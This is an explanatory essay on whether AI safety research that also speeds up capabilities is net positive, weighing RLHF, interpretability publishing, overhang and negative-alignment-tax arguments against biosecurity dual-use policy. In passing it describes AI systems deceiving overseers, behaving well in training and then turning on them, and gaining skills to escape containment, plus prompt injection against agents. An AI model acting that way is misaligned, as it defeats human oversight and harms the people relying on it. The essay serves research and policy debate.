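# Judging whether AI safety work that also advances capabilities is net positive

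## How safety research can make AI more capable, and why biosecurity is the comparison

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described a way to make language models, programs that generate text, do what their users ask. The team worked on alignment at the AI company OpenAI, so the aim was safety, and the new models made up facts less often. But people who compared answers also preferred a small model trained this way to GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size, which made the method valuable to anyone selling a language model.

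Results like this are a problem for safety researchers. Many of them expect the worst dangers to come from AI systems more powerful than today's, and they want to know how to control such systems before anyone builds one. If their research helps people build those systems sooner, it may reduce safety as much as it improves it. Researchers disagree about how often that happens, and about what to do when it might.

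### Safety work and capabilities

Safety work is research intended to reduce the harm that AI systems may do. Much of it concerns alignment, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) defines as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Capabilities are what a system can do, and how well, whether or not anyone wants it done. A capability side effect is an advance in capabilities that results from safety work. Writers on AI forums often call this a "capabilities externality".

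This definition classifies safety work by its intention because its effects are hard to foresee. Physicists studying the motions of the planets found laws that also govern falling objects on Earth. Similarly, a researcher who learns how a model stores facts cannot know in advance who will use the finding. Researchers also disagree about which effects are good because they disagree about where the danger lies. Not all work outside safety advances general capabilities. For example, a better program for reading X-rays improves one product but probably does little to advance the systems that worry people most.

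The OpenAI method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request. A second model, the reward model, learned from these rankings to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, the language model produced new answers, the reward model scored them, and training adjusted the language model to raise its score.

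The contractors preferred the new model to a GPT-3 model of the same size about 85% of the time. On tasks where answers should use only information from the request, the new models made something up in 21% of cases, against 41% for GPT-3. It is debatable whether this counts as a gain in capabilities. GPT-3 could already do many of the same tasks if the user worded the request carefully enough, and RLHF at first lowered scores on several standard language tests, an effect the team called an "alignment tax" and later greatly reduced. So the training seems largely to have drawn out abilities the model already had. That distinction would matter little to a customer, and people still dispute how far RLHF hastened ChatGPT and the investment that followed it.

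Another branch of safety work, interpretability, studies what happens inside a neural network when it produces an output. A neural network consists of many simple computing units, and training adjusts the connections between them. Even the network's developers cannot tell from those connections why it gave a particular answer. Much interpretability research, like much of the work on RLHF, takes place in frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

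### Four routes from safety to capabilities

Sometimes a safety result is itself a capabilities advance. For example, a researcher who works out how a network packs many concepts into few units might learn from that finding how to build a network that needs less computing power.

A result can also inspire capability research without itself improving capabilities. Interpretability researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads", parts of a language model that detect a repeated pattern in a text and continue it. Two teams working on capabilities later took that description as a core motivation.

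Safety research also produces tools that can advance capabilities. A safety team can use a method that shows whether a model has learned a certain concept to look for signs of deception, and a product team can use the same method to find out much sooner whether the latest round of training worked.

The last way safety work can advance capabilities is by increasing sales. It makes a system more useful, so customers buy more of it, and the money pays for larger models. The current example is AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, report that doubts about reliability and security are a leading obstacle to the adoption of agents. A defence against "prompt injection", in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, protects users and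 also removes a reason not to buy an agent. Casper and Mindermann limit their subject to research that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful", and they count faster adoption as a benefit. Someone who thinks AI is already advancing too fast would count it as a harm.

These routes call for different precautions. Keeping an idea secret prevents it from inspiring others, at least for a time. Secrecy does much less to prevent commercial use, because a lab can build an unpublished method into its own products.

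### Net positive compared with what

Safety work is net positive if it leaves expected harm lower than it would otherwise have been. Expected harm is the sum of all possible harms, each weighted by its probability. "Otherwise" can mean that nobody did the work, or that somebody did it but kept the result private. These two comparisons can give different answers.

A capability side effect does not by itself settle whether a safety project is worth doing or publishing. Suppose expected harm is 100, on an invented scale, if a team never does a project. If the team does it and shares the result with a few safety researchers, harm falls to 97. If the team publishes, more safety researchers benefit, but capability researchers also learn something, and harm rises to 102. The project is then worth doing, but only if the result stays private. If publishing instead lowered harm to 94, it would be the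 better choice even though it would still help capability researchers.

The comparison has to account for what other people would have done. If another team would have found the same result six months later, the work's counterfactual effect, meaning how much it changes what would have happened anyway, is roughly a six-month head start for both safety and capabilities. Bengio and colleagues similarly define the "marginal risk" of releasing a model as the risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Teams can also use this reasoning to excuse publishing early. If several teams do so because each assumes someone else would soon have published, the result may appear well before any of them needed to release it.

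Doing the work and publishing it are therefore separate choices. The philosophy paper *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* makes the same distinction, describing a dilemma that can arise over a project likely to create new knowledge or one likely to spread existing knowledge. A team can also choose how widely to share its work. It can send a draft to a few trusted colleagues, post it on a forum where most readers care about safety, or present it at a large conference where most of the audience does not.

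The separation is imperfect because staff change jobs, people share drafts, and nobody can recall a paper once it is online. In the invented example, a team that expects its result to leak should compare 100 with a number close to 102, and on those figures it should not start the project.

### A technology tree

The effect of a result also depends on what people already know. Writers on AI alignment forums have pictured this as a technology tree, like those in strategy games, in which each discovery is a node that makes later nodes easier to reach. Far along the branches are several kinds of superintelligent AI, meaning AI well beyond human ability. Some kinds do what people want and others do not, and the hastiest developers will start to build any kind that comes within reach. Some people exploring the tree follow their curiosity, some want the nearest profitable node, and some rush toward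 whichever kind of superintelligence is closest. Safety-minded researchers hope to reach a safe kind before anyone reaches a dangerous one, but they cannot control the others, so they have to ask what everyone else will do with each new discovery.

On this view, a result is good if giving it to everyone today would improve the odds of reaching a safe AI system before a dangerous one, and bad if it would worsen them. For example, a method might keep an AI agent working dependably on one task for weeks. If researchers can already reliably check what goals a system picked up in training, the method mostly makes trustworthy agents more useful. If nobody can check yet, and a dangerous system lacks only the ability to work dependably for long periods, the same method makes that system possible. Hardware can also change the answer, because an algorithm that is harmless on today's chips may be harmful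 on much faster ones.

Drawing the tree is useful even though nobody can see it in advance, because two researchers who disagree about a paper may find that they actually disagree about which later discovery it leads to. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, which concerns synthetic biology, makes a related criticism of biosecurity policy. It objects to rules that judge separate "pieces" of research, because they overlook how complicated innovation is and how much else a weapon-maker would have to master. Considering those other requirements makes a single biology paper look less dangerous, but it can make an AI paper look more dangerous, since the frontier labs already have most of what they would need to use a new idea.

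### Why biologists faced the question earlier

Biologists discuss this problem as dual-use research. The World Health Organization's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) describes dual-use research of concern (DURC) as work done for peaceful and beneficial ends that someone could easily misapply to do harm, with little or no modification. Gain-of-function research gives a biological agent new properties or strengthens those it has. The contested part is work likely to make a potential pandemic pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. The United States Government (2026) now prohibits federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research. Biologists faced the question before AI researchers did because their hazard was more immediate. Imperiale and Casadevall (2018), in *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*,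 point out that biological weapons could copy themselves and would be easy to make with widely available expertise.

Before biologists faced this question, some physicists who worked on the atomic bomb, or considered doing so, doubted whether they should. Similar doubts had arisen in biology by 1971. In *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?*, Pollack and Cobb (2022) describe how Pollack heard of a planned genetic experiment and feared that it might cause cancer in people. The debate that followed helped lead to the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists discussed how to work safely with recombinant DNA, genetic material joined from different sources. Their fears now appear greatly overstated, according to *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, and the field loosened its guidelines over time. This is a reason to make rules that can change, and to be wary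 of certainty about how dangerous an untried line of research will be.

The early debate was about accidents. *Dual-use decision making* dates policymakers' attention to deliberate misuse to 2001. That year, Australian scientists studying a mouse virus produced a strain that killed even vaccinated animals, and someone in the United States mailed letters containing anthrax, which infected 22 people and killed five. A 2004 report from the US National Research Council introduced the phrase "dual use dilemma", but Imperiale and Casadevall (2015) recall in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* that most people paid the problem little attention until a dispute over papers on bird flu. They add that the debate has since moved largely from misuse back to laboratory safety. An accident can happen whether or not anyone publishes, so in biology too, doing the work carries its own risk.

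WHO considers its principles on dual-use research applicable to other sciences, but the comparison with AI is inexact. In biology, the usual fear is that a malicious person will use a published result or that something will escape from a laboratory. AI safety research can advance capabilities without malice or accident, because companies that want better products can use a safety result to build a more powerful system. Deliberate misuse of alignment methods is a separate concern, which *Position* (2026) raises about censorship without calling for alignment research to stop. Oversight in biology is also incomplete. WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) acknowledges that no international standard exists for weighing the risks and benefits of such research, and that many researchers may not notice when their work has a dual use.

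People hold roughly four views on AI safety work that also advances capabilities. Some researchers would pursue the work and publish it, because alignment is hard and open research lets more people help to solve it. Others would share results only with a trusted few, or avoid the riskiest projects altogether, because capability researchers outnumber safety researchers and nobody can undo a publication. Those who favour differential progress would accept only work that advances safety more than capabilities. Others would have outside reviewers decide, as people in biosecurity have tried to do.

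## The case for pursuing and publishing the work

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021, and led the team applying it to language models for part of that time. After ChatGPT's success, some safety researchers blamed RLHF for the rush of investment in AI. In 2023 Christiano replied that the early research was worth doing, for reasons that would also justify much other safety work.

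### Basic solutions first

Christiano expects the simplest workable approach to alignment to resemble RLHF, perhaps with AI helping people to judge the likely consequences of a system's actions. He also expects simple versions to have problems, because people may be unable to tell whether an action is good, and a system could behave well in training, then turn on its overseers too fast for anyone to respond. But before 2017 most researchers he spoke to took little interest in these dangers, because they thought training AI on expensive human judgements would never be practical. He worked on RLHF partly to show that it was practical, so that people would start on the harder problems.

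His main argument is that progress on those problems is hard before anyone has built the basic solution. Few people will study a flaw in RLHF if nobody has built RLHF or seen the flaw. Once a system exists, researchers can experiment on it, find out which fears were justified, and drop work that has become unnecessary. A lot of earlier alignment research mattered only if learning from people took impractical amounts of feedback, and RLHF showed that it did not.

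RLHF also provides components for more ambitious methods. In "debate", AI systems argue against each other and a person judges which one is right. In "recursive reward modelling", AI assistants help people evaluate work that is too difficult to evaluate alone. Both methods need a model that can learn from scarce human judgements, as RLHF's reward model does.

Finally, the work gives researchers engineering experience. Christiano thinks that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, often dismisses plans as too complicated when some of them are not much more complex than RLHF. Researchers who avoided everything that makes AI useful might do almost no engineering, and would then struggle to put any alignment method into practice. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* similarly argues to individuals that safety researchers who know the latest models work faster and have a better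 chance of getting their methods into products.

One objection is that RLHF hides problems, since it trains a model to produce answers that look good, including some that are bad. Christiano replies that researchers can still train models without it. He also doubts that companies without RLHF would have looked for a deeper solution, and thinks they would probably have patched the visible faults in cruder ways.

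The timing of the work is harder to defend. Christiano expected debate and similar methods to start working on fairly small language models, and he was wrong by a factor of about 100. Most of the research meant to follow RLHF worked poorly even on GPT-3. He finds this the most convincing argument against his early work, because safety researchers could have spent those years on methods suited to smaller models and left RLHF until others developed it. The experience they gained was still useful, but starting early helped less than he had hoped.

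Christiano does not think that RLHF research is automatically net positive, either. He wants each project to come with an argument that it addresses an important failure, for example by getting correct answers where people cannot easily judge them, or by finding cases where a model has information that its answers to users leave out. He also opposes building larger models sooner to study their dangers sooner, because he thinks safety researchers can do most of that work when the models arrive anyway. He accepts that most of the benefits he claims disappear if the whole approach of training on human judgements cannot work.

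### The overhang argument

If safety researchers tried to gain time by declining to make AI more helpful, Christiano thinks they would later lose most of it. When AI systems are awkward to use, people underestimate what the underlying models can do, and companies spend less on training them. Meanwhile, the potential for rapid progress builds up, which forum writers call an "overhang". When someone makes the models easy to use, people realise their mistake, and spending rises quickly from a low base.

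Christiano would prefer the first AI systems capable of transforming society to cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion, because a company that has spent only $1 billion can much more easily spend ten times as much on its next model. He compares keeping AI unhelpful to lobbying against improvements in the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters oppose new ones. That might keep taxes down, but it would make the existing ones do more harm.

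The argument depends on when safety research is most useful. Christiano expects most of the effective work to happen when AI systems are close to being dangerous, because they won't show realistic forms of deception or find serious ways to cheat in training until then. If so, an extra year in 2018 did little for safety, and a sudden jump later would shorten the most useful period. Progress on other work depends more on how much time passes. *differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, a 2026 forum post, mentions campaigning for a pause in AI development, raising money for promising techniques, and developing technology to verify how others use computing power. People who put their hopes in such work have more reason to value an extra year early on.

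Even on Christiano's account, the overhang cancels most but not all of the benefit of delay. The argument is also hard to check, because nobody can observe the jump that a delay would have caused. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* asks for a higher standard of proof from anyone who uses this argument or who says that an advance would soon have happened anyway. Companies already have strong incentives to advance capabilities, and the few alignment researchers have little time to rebut every justification for doing so. The concern is reasonable, because people could describe almost any undeveloped capability as an overhang and use that to justify developing it.

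The argument was also stronger when Christiano began than it is now. Before ChatGPT, most people had little idea what language models could do, and companies had plenty of room to increase their spending. Now that companies are investing heavily in AI agents, a safety researcher who makes agents more useful prompts much less new spending.

### Publishing interpretability research

Christiano defended OpenAI's work on RLHF after OpenAI had already published it. Interpretability researchers still had most of their publication decisions to make in 2023, when two AI safety researchers, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, asked colleagues how much of the field's work to publish.

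Hobbhahn and Chan gave five benefits of publishing. Alignment is probably hard enough to need many people, who can coordinate only if they can read one another's work. Publishing lets newcomers and people without connections build on existing work. It gives researchers and their organisations a reputation, which helps them find jobs and funding. Papers at large conferences attract people who had never heard of the field. Researchers also check their results more carefully when they expect strangers to read them, and they get better criticism.

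Some of these benefits need a larger audience than others. A team can get good criticism from a few trusted colleagues, but it cannot recruit people who never see its work. Hobbhahn and Chan thought most of the direct benefit to alignment came from a fairly small group working on similar topics, so the case for publishing as widely as possible rests mainly on recruitment and careers.

They knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had also made it more capable, but they warned that this might only mean the tools were still too weak to help anyone. A tool good enough to help with alignment would probably help capability researchers too, so later interpretability work might advance capabilities even if earlier work had not.

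Richard Ngo, one of the people Hobbhahn and Chan asked, would publish almost all research of this kind. He thought safety researchers should worry about it much less than about other questions, such as how the effective altruism movement deals with AI labs. He suspected that the objections came more from a moral rule against contributing to capabilities than from an estimate of the consequences. His judgement about priorities would change if a single interpretability result turned out to matter a great deal. Hobbhahn and Chan thought this possible because they expected a few findings to have most of the effect, whether good or bad.

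Stephen Casper pointed out that many techniques that make a network easier to understand also make it worse at its task, such as forcing it to pass information through a narrow channel or dividing it into separate modules. He thought it might be especially important to publish work on these techniques, because safety researchers can learn from them, while capability researchers have little reason to copy a method that lowers performance.

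Casper's point applies best to methods that change how a network is built or trained. The loss of performance from these methods also gives companies a reason not to use the safer network. His point applies less well to discoveries about existing networks, such as induction heads, which don't reduce performance and may suggest a better design. Casper recognised exceptions, including tools for editing what a model has learned. He also thought it was often better not to do research that was too dangerous to publish.

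Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, agreed that the choice of project usually matters more than the choice to publish. He argued that if publishing a result would do harm, the researcher should probably have worked on something else. He was most concerned that the field reward people for understanding models, and thought it would be sad if researchers gained status by making models perform better. He would still ask whether a result directly helps capability researchers without improving anyone's understanding. But he thought it too difficult and too paralysing to trace every indirect effect, such as what someone might build on a basic discovery. He told newcomers to worry less, since a first project without a mentor is unlikely to produce good research, let alone a dangerous advance.

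This advice works for most projects, but it helps little with a project that is worth doing only if the result stays private. Nanda's hopes for the field may also conflict with each other. He wanted a large field that included academics, some of them excited about capabilities, but academics bring their own aims. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* recommends that researchers look for methods with "a clear path from analysis to improvement". If many of the people who join share that aim, the field may come to reward work that Nanda hoped it would not reward.

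### Safety as a competitive advantage

Some people think that safety research should advance capabilities. An "alignment tax" is the extra money, time or performance given up to make an AI system aligned. If the aligned system performs better than the alternative, the tax is negative. *The case for a negative alignment tax* assumes that competition will keep pushing companies towards more capable AI whatever safety researchers do. It argues that companies will therefore avoid a safety method that slows them down unless a government requires it, but will adopt one that improves their products even without a law, because they would otherwise fall behind. Its main example is RLHF, which even companies that cared little about alignment had a reason to adopt.

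Supporters took this argument to policymakers in Washington in early 2025, when many there regarded safety as an obstacle to American competitiveness. They compared safety work with solar power, which became attractive to people with no interest in the environment after research and investment cut its cost from $100 a watt in the 1970s to less than 30 cents.

*The case for a negative alignment tax* also reports a survey of more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70% disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work with "some probability" of also advancing capabilities, and about 65% disagreed that the two goals are mutually exclusive. The survey shows that few would forbid all overlap, but because "some probability" could be tiny, it shows little about how large a side effect they would accept.

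The best reply is that a system can be useful on average without being safe at the point where it could do great harm. Suppose a new training method halves the mistakes an AI agent makes in office work. Customers will want it, and its alignment tax is negative in the ordinary sense. But the method may do nothing to stop a much more capable agent from deceiving its overseers, and a safe agent of that kind may still be far harder to build than a dangerous one. Solar power is a weak comparison because a buyer can measure the electricity from a solar panel, but cannot tell from an AI system's everyday behaviour what it would do with much more power.

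Christiano, who defends safety work that makes AI more useful, agrees with this reply. He cares about how safe AI systems are once they reach a given level of capability. A weak system that gets better at understanding what people want is no safer in the relevant sense, because it was never going to kill anyone. *Defining alignment research* similarly treats alignment and capabilities as primarily properties of AI systems, not of research. A supporter of the negative tax accepted that improving capabilities through alignment research does not necessarily make safe AI easier to build than unsafe AI, but hoped for methods that make systems more capable by making them safer. RLHF does not clearly meet that standard, since it rewards answers that people like, including answers that deceive them.

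Recent evidence suggests that making a model safer does not always reduce its performance. In 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents working as alignment researchers had found ways to reduce deception in a model while preserving its capabilities. The best method also worked on a model 4.5 times larger. Results like this give companies less excuse for leaving safety out. But competitors have no commercial reason to adopt a method that only preserves capabilities, so the result does not show that safety methods will spread on their own.

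### Making AI better at safety research

Some safety researchers now improve certain capabilities on purpose. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) presents three tests of how well AI models handle the kinds of argument common in philosophy and in thinking about the future of AI. The team, from Anthropic and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, hopes that AI will help people understand and plan for the risks it creates. Much of that work involves questions that experiments cannot easily settle. Like other tools from safety research, the tests may advance the capability they measure.

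MATS's project description *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)* argues that AI will soon do most important work, including work on alignment, so it needs to do that work well. It acknowledges that many of the necessary skills, such as coding and some kinds of forecasting, also contribute to the danger, and that AI companies already work on them. The project therefore aims to improve skills that are net positive for the future.

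It may be difficult to improve those skills without improving others too. *differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* points out that AI systems are unreliable at messy reasoning without clear right answers, which holds back both alignment and capability research. Training on logic problems has improved models' performance on unrelated mathematics tests, so training on philosophy might also have wider effects. According to the post, better reasoning is also probably not the main thing missing, because people could not safely hand alignment research to a model they did not trust, however clever it was.

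A defender of the work replied that current models are aligned enough to help with research, so making them more competent makes them more helpful. Capability researchers had also told the defender that a philosophy dataset wouldn't improve a model much in general, because it was too far from what customers want. The defender compared the work to teaching a model Ainu, a language with very few living speakers, which could greatly improve its Ainu without improving its ability to debate ethics in English. If the work did produce general techniques, the companies would probably have discovered them anyway, since they already try so hard to find them.

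The defender was more worried about skills that would help an AI system escape human control but that companies are not trying to improve, such as finding flaws in the measures meant to contain it. Few people work on these skills, so a safety researcher could accidentally improve them a lot. The argument that somebody else would have done the work is therefore convincing only where many other people are trying.

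*when capabilities work is the safe bet* goes further, arguing that a safety-minded researcher could do more good by improving language models than by making them safer. Suppose that the first superintelligent AI is as likely to be a language model as some other kind of system, and that the chance of catastrophe is 20% with a language model and 60% with anything else. With these invented numbers, the total risk is 40%. Safety research that cuts the risk from language models to 18% lowers the total to 39%, while capability research that makes a language model 60% likely to come first lowers it to 36%. But the calculation leaves out time. If the capability research also brings superintelligence forward by several years, safety researchers may have less time to reduce either risk, and the advantage could disappear.

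### If safety work is a large share of progress

Christiano argues that safety research probably contributes little to capabilities, because safety researchers are a small part of the field and are not trying to speed it up, and because each extra researcher in a crowded field adds less than the one before. Ngo's low ranking of the problem and Nanda's decision not to trace indirect effects both depend on something like this claim being true.

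The overhang argument would still hold in a weaker form. Avoiding the work would then cause a longer delay and probably a larger jump afterwards. But if the jump cancelled 80% of the delay, a ten-day delay would gain two days on net, and a two-year delay would gain nearly five months, which could be worth having.

Other arguments do not depend on the size of the share. People would still learn from building RLHF and reuse its parts in later methods, although a large enough side effect could outweigh those benefits. Casper's argument is about techniques that lower performance, so it holds however much the rest of safety research contributes to capabilities.

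The argument from a negative alignment tax works only when a safety method also advances capabilities substantially, because competitors won't feel forced to adopt the method unless it makes their systems noticeably better. A researcher therefore cannot defend the same method by saying both that it barely advances capabilities and that every company will have to use it.

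## The case for holding back

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence, has long supported interpretability research but thinks some of it should eventually become private. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, from spring 2023, he guessed that the field was not yet close to discoveries that would greatly advance capabilities, and he accepted that secrecy would slow the field's growth. But he expected researchers to come across serious capability improvements before they understood AI well enough to make it safe, so they would need to start working in private before then.

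Soares wanted researchers from different organisations to form a network, share their findings freely within it, and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He thought it much more important for people who work directly on capabilities to keep their results private than for alignment researchers to do so. When he asked researchers that May to stop advancing capabilities, he made an exception for advances that were an unwanted side effect of alignment work.

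### If interpretability succeeds

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, made a stronger version of this argument in Hobbhahn and Chan's *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* (2023). Like Hobbhahn and Chan, he suspects that interpretability research has barely affected capabilities only because its tools are weak. He argues that to align AI and detect deception, people probably need to understand language models well enough to write one by hand as ordinary code, without training, that performs about as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. Developers found current designs largely through guesswork, so someone who understood the models that well could probably design far better ones.

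A commenter on the post compared this with quantum mechanics, which does not have separate parts for building reactors and building bombs. In *SLT for AI Safety* (2025), Jesse Hoogland described an even closer overlap, in which developers use essentially the same methods to align models as to make them more capable, and the main difference is the training data. The same methods can still produce different results, because data that teaches a model to be honest need not teach it to program.

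*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, about an AI design called Hungry Hungry Hippos, treats capability side effects as a strong reason not to publish most good interpretability research. But Bushnaq's argument implies that most current work is safe to publish, because current tools explain too little to help capability researchers much. It is hard to know when that changes, and the commenter expected that people would often learn only years after publication whether an insight had helped alignment or capabilities more.

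If researchers published methods that reliably detect deception in the most capable models, and nobody managed to use those methods to build better models, understanding for alignment would look much easier to separate from understanding for capabilities than Bushnaq expects. Until the tools are that good, the lack of side effects on capabilities is compatible with both Bushnaq's view and the opposing one.

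Secrecy also does more harm if interpretability depends on good software rather than on a few brilliant insights. Another commenter pointed out that software improves because thousands of people use it, complain about it and fix small faults. They would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if everyone could then look inside their own models fairly easily. A researcher might get some of the benefits of both openness and secrecy by publishing the software and withholding a rare insight about network design, but software that reveals a model's faults also helps people improve the model.

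Soares's network has a practical problem too, because many interpretability researchers work for frontier labs. A researcher can promise not to advance capabilities, but cannot easily stop an employer from using the research. Commenters on Hobbhahn and Chan's post disagreed about how serious this is. Some thought Anthropic's interpretability team must feel pressure to do work that excites its colleagues, while others thought the team chose its own projects and didn't want to advance capabilities.

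### Control makes AI easier to sell

In 2024, Andrew Critch, who has followed debates about existential risk for more than a decade, extended a similar concern to safety research in general, arguing that advances in safety and alignment almost always bring powerful AI sooner. Companies quickly use better control over AI to release products and to build better tools for their own developers, who then work faster on the next system. An obedient AI will help its user write code for a dangerous AI, and a truthful one will answer questions about how to build it.

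Critch argued that no technical result is safe in itself, because its effect depends on who uses it and what they do with it. Researchers therefore have to predict how companies and governments will behave, and can't assume that a project is good for humanity just because it belongs to a field called alignment. He did not conclude that researchers should stop safety work that also advances capabilities, or keep it secret. He thought that getting powerful AI sooner could sometimes be safer, for example if it avoided an overhang of computing power, and he was glad that OpenAI had released GPT-4 quickly.

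An earlier forum essay explained how a safety method could do harm even if it worked. A household robot that occasionally kills a baby will not sell. Research that prevents these accidents makes the robot profitable and encourages the company to build a more powerful one. If the more powerful robot is dangerous in new ways, the company may release it, wrongly believing that the problem is solved. Companies may also accept more risk than they should, because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

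Suppose a company will release a system only if the chance of catastrophe is below 5%. If safety research lowers the chance from 10% to 4%, the company releases a system it would otherwise have kept back, and the public's risk from that system rises from zero to 4%. If the company would have released the system anyway, the same research reduces the risk from 10% to 4%. This argument for holding back therefore depends on whether safety problems stop companies from releasing AI. Evidence that companies ignore serious problems when they want to sell something would weaken the argument.

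The 2026 post *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* (the probability of catastrophe) describes another way safety research could backfire. Without regulation, only cautious labs will adopt new safeguards, which will slow them down. Reckless labs will move ahead, attract more investment and use their better models to improve the next ones. The post acknowledges that its weakest premise is that caution slows a lab down. Critch's argument gives a reason to doubt this, since a lab that controls its models better may also sell more of them. But both could be right about different kinds of research. A training method that makes models obedient probably speeds up the labs that use it, while a long series of tests before each release slows them down.

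The post recommends more money for lobbying and policy work. If governments made every lab follow the same safety rules, new safeguards would no longer put cautious labs at a disadvantage. This is a reason to combine safety research with regulation, but only a weak reason to keep the research secret.

### More people are looking for capabilities

If a result's effect depends on who uses it, safety researchers have reason to worry about how many of its users will work on capabilities. Around the start of 2023, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people worked full-time on alignment, and that capability research received roughly 1,000 times as much funding as safety research. If a paper contains one idea useful for safety and another useful for capabilities, far more people have the money and motive to develop the capability idea. One commenter on interpretability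 complained that whenever researchers understand their networks a little better, someone uses that understanding to build larger and more complicated networks that nobody understands.

One forum writer went much further than Soares and argued that researchers should share almost all ideas about AI only with trusted alignment researchers. The writer claimed that alignment is harder than building an unaligned superintelligence and that more of the work has to happen in sequence, so alignment researchers need the extra time more. The writer also objected to drawing attention to dangerous ideas that were already public, because even a widely known idea can still reach more people.

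But the small size of the safety field is also a reason to publish. Suppose there are ten capability researchers for every safety researcher, all equally good, and that secrecy would make safety researchers half as productive. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities, capability research would speed up by only about 10%. On these assumptions, general secrecy would slow safety research by 50%, far more than it could slow capability research.

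People who favour holding back reply that some safety results help capabilities far more than the number of safety researchers would suggest, and their usual example is RLHF. This is a good reason to treat exceptional results differently. Suppose safety researchers need another ten years and the first dangerous AI is twelve years away. General secrecy would be a disaster if it meant that safety researchers needed 20 years and dangerous AI arrived in 13. But if publishing one particular result would bring dangerous AI forward to year nine, it is worth withholding even if that delays safety researchers by a year, because they would still finish in year eleven, a year before dangerous AI arrives.

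Secrecy also deprives researchers of criticism, which alignment researchers may need more than capability researchers do. A capability researcher can make a change and see whether the model's scores improve. Nobody has an equally clear test of whether a theory about deceptive AI is correct, so alignment researchers depend more on other people to notice their mistakes. Capability researchers also tend to ignore ideas that nobody has tested, which makes an untested idea in a safety paper less dangerous to publish. Members of a trusted group may share mistaken assumptions. A group can also be too reluctant to talk even to its allies, as one person at MIRI later said of its policy of keeping most results private.

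One critic of open publication suggested recruiting newcomers by inviting promising people to research workshops, because publicity also inspires capability researchers. But the organisers can invite only people they already know about.

The best reason for caution is that a researcher who withholds a result can still publish it later, but nobody can withdraw it once it has spread. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes often applies this reasoning to his own ideas about how to build AI. If an idea is correct and important, people will need to discover it before they can build very powerful AI, so someone else will eventually publish it. Byrnes can keep thinking about it in the meantime and discuss it freely afterwards.

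Holding an idea back works best when other safety researchers do not yet need it. If they could have used it to solve a problem, they cannot recover the time they lost while it was secret. Starting a project can also be hard to reverse. The essay about the household robot suggested continuing uncertain safety research because a research programme is easier to stop than to start, but a commenter replied that stopping can be very hard once people earn their living from it.

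### AI assistants for alignment research

In 2022 OpenAI planned to build AI systems that were better than people at alignment research, then use them to align more powerful systems. One critic pointed out that these assistants could also do capability research, and that competition would encourage labs to use them that way. At the time, OpenAI had about 100 researchers working mainly on capabilities and 30 on alignment. An assistant that tripled everyone's productivity would preserve that ratio while bringing dangerous AI closer. The company could also justify building each more powerful assistant by saying it would do better alignment research.

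In *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025), Abram Demski argues that safety researchers should help make AI better at recognising what it does not know and correcting its mistakes, even though this would probably advance capabilities too. Demski worries that AI will produce alignment research that looks convincing but is wrong, and that a lab will rely on it when building a superintelligence. Researchers can quickly test whether a change improves a model today, but they cannot easily test whether it will cause trouble several generations later. An unreliable AI assistant could therefore be useful enough to speed up AI development while still giving bad advice about the long-term dangers of that development.

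Bushnaq asked in reply how anyone would stop people from using the improved assistants to speed up capability research just as much. Otherwise, safety would remain as far behind as before, and people would have less time to respond. Another commenter said that if the work brought useful assistants and dangerous AI forward by the same amount, it would achieve nothing. Alignment researchers who only wanted better assistants could wait six months and use whatever the labs had built by then.

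Like other arguments that somebody else will do the work anyway, this one is weaker for skills that the labs neglect. The commenter agreed that safety researchers should look for improvements that help them without removing the main obstacles to dangerous AI. Demski's case also depends on how the labs behave. An AI that reports uncertainty about whether a plan is safe will help only if its developers then stop, and Demski accepted that sharing capability insights would be a bad idea if the leading labs ignored such warnings. Evidence that labs slow down when their own systems report such uncertainty, or that they reserve most of their assistants' time for safety, would weaken Bushnaq's objection. Many of the labs' leaders have themselves asked the US government to support ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI research, in a 2026 statement reproduced by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

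### When caution stops useful work

People can connect almost any work on AI with faster progress if they try hard enough. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines*, a 2023 post, argues that this was paralysing safety researchers. It says some had become afraid to publish alignment research or work in AI at all, and that the small delay they achieved was not worth the safety work lost.

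The post distinguishes between a government that makes everyone slow down, labs that agree to slow down together, and individuals who withdraw on their own. When individuals withdraw, the labs lose only people who worry about the dangers. The labs continue with staff who care less, hire fewer alignment researchers, and pay less attention to outside alignment research. Governments may also become less likely to act, because they are more likely to believe warnings from respected AI researchers. One commenter doubted the last point, arguing that Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, two prominent AI scientists who warn about the dangers, are more credible because they do not work for a leading lab.

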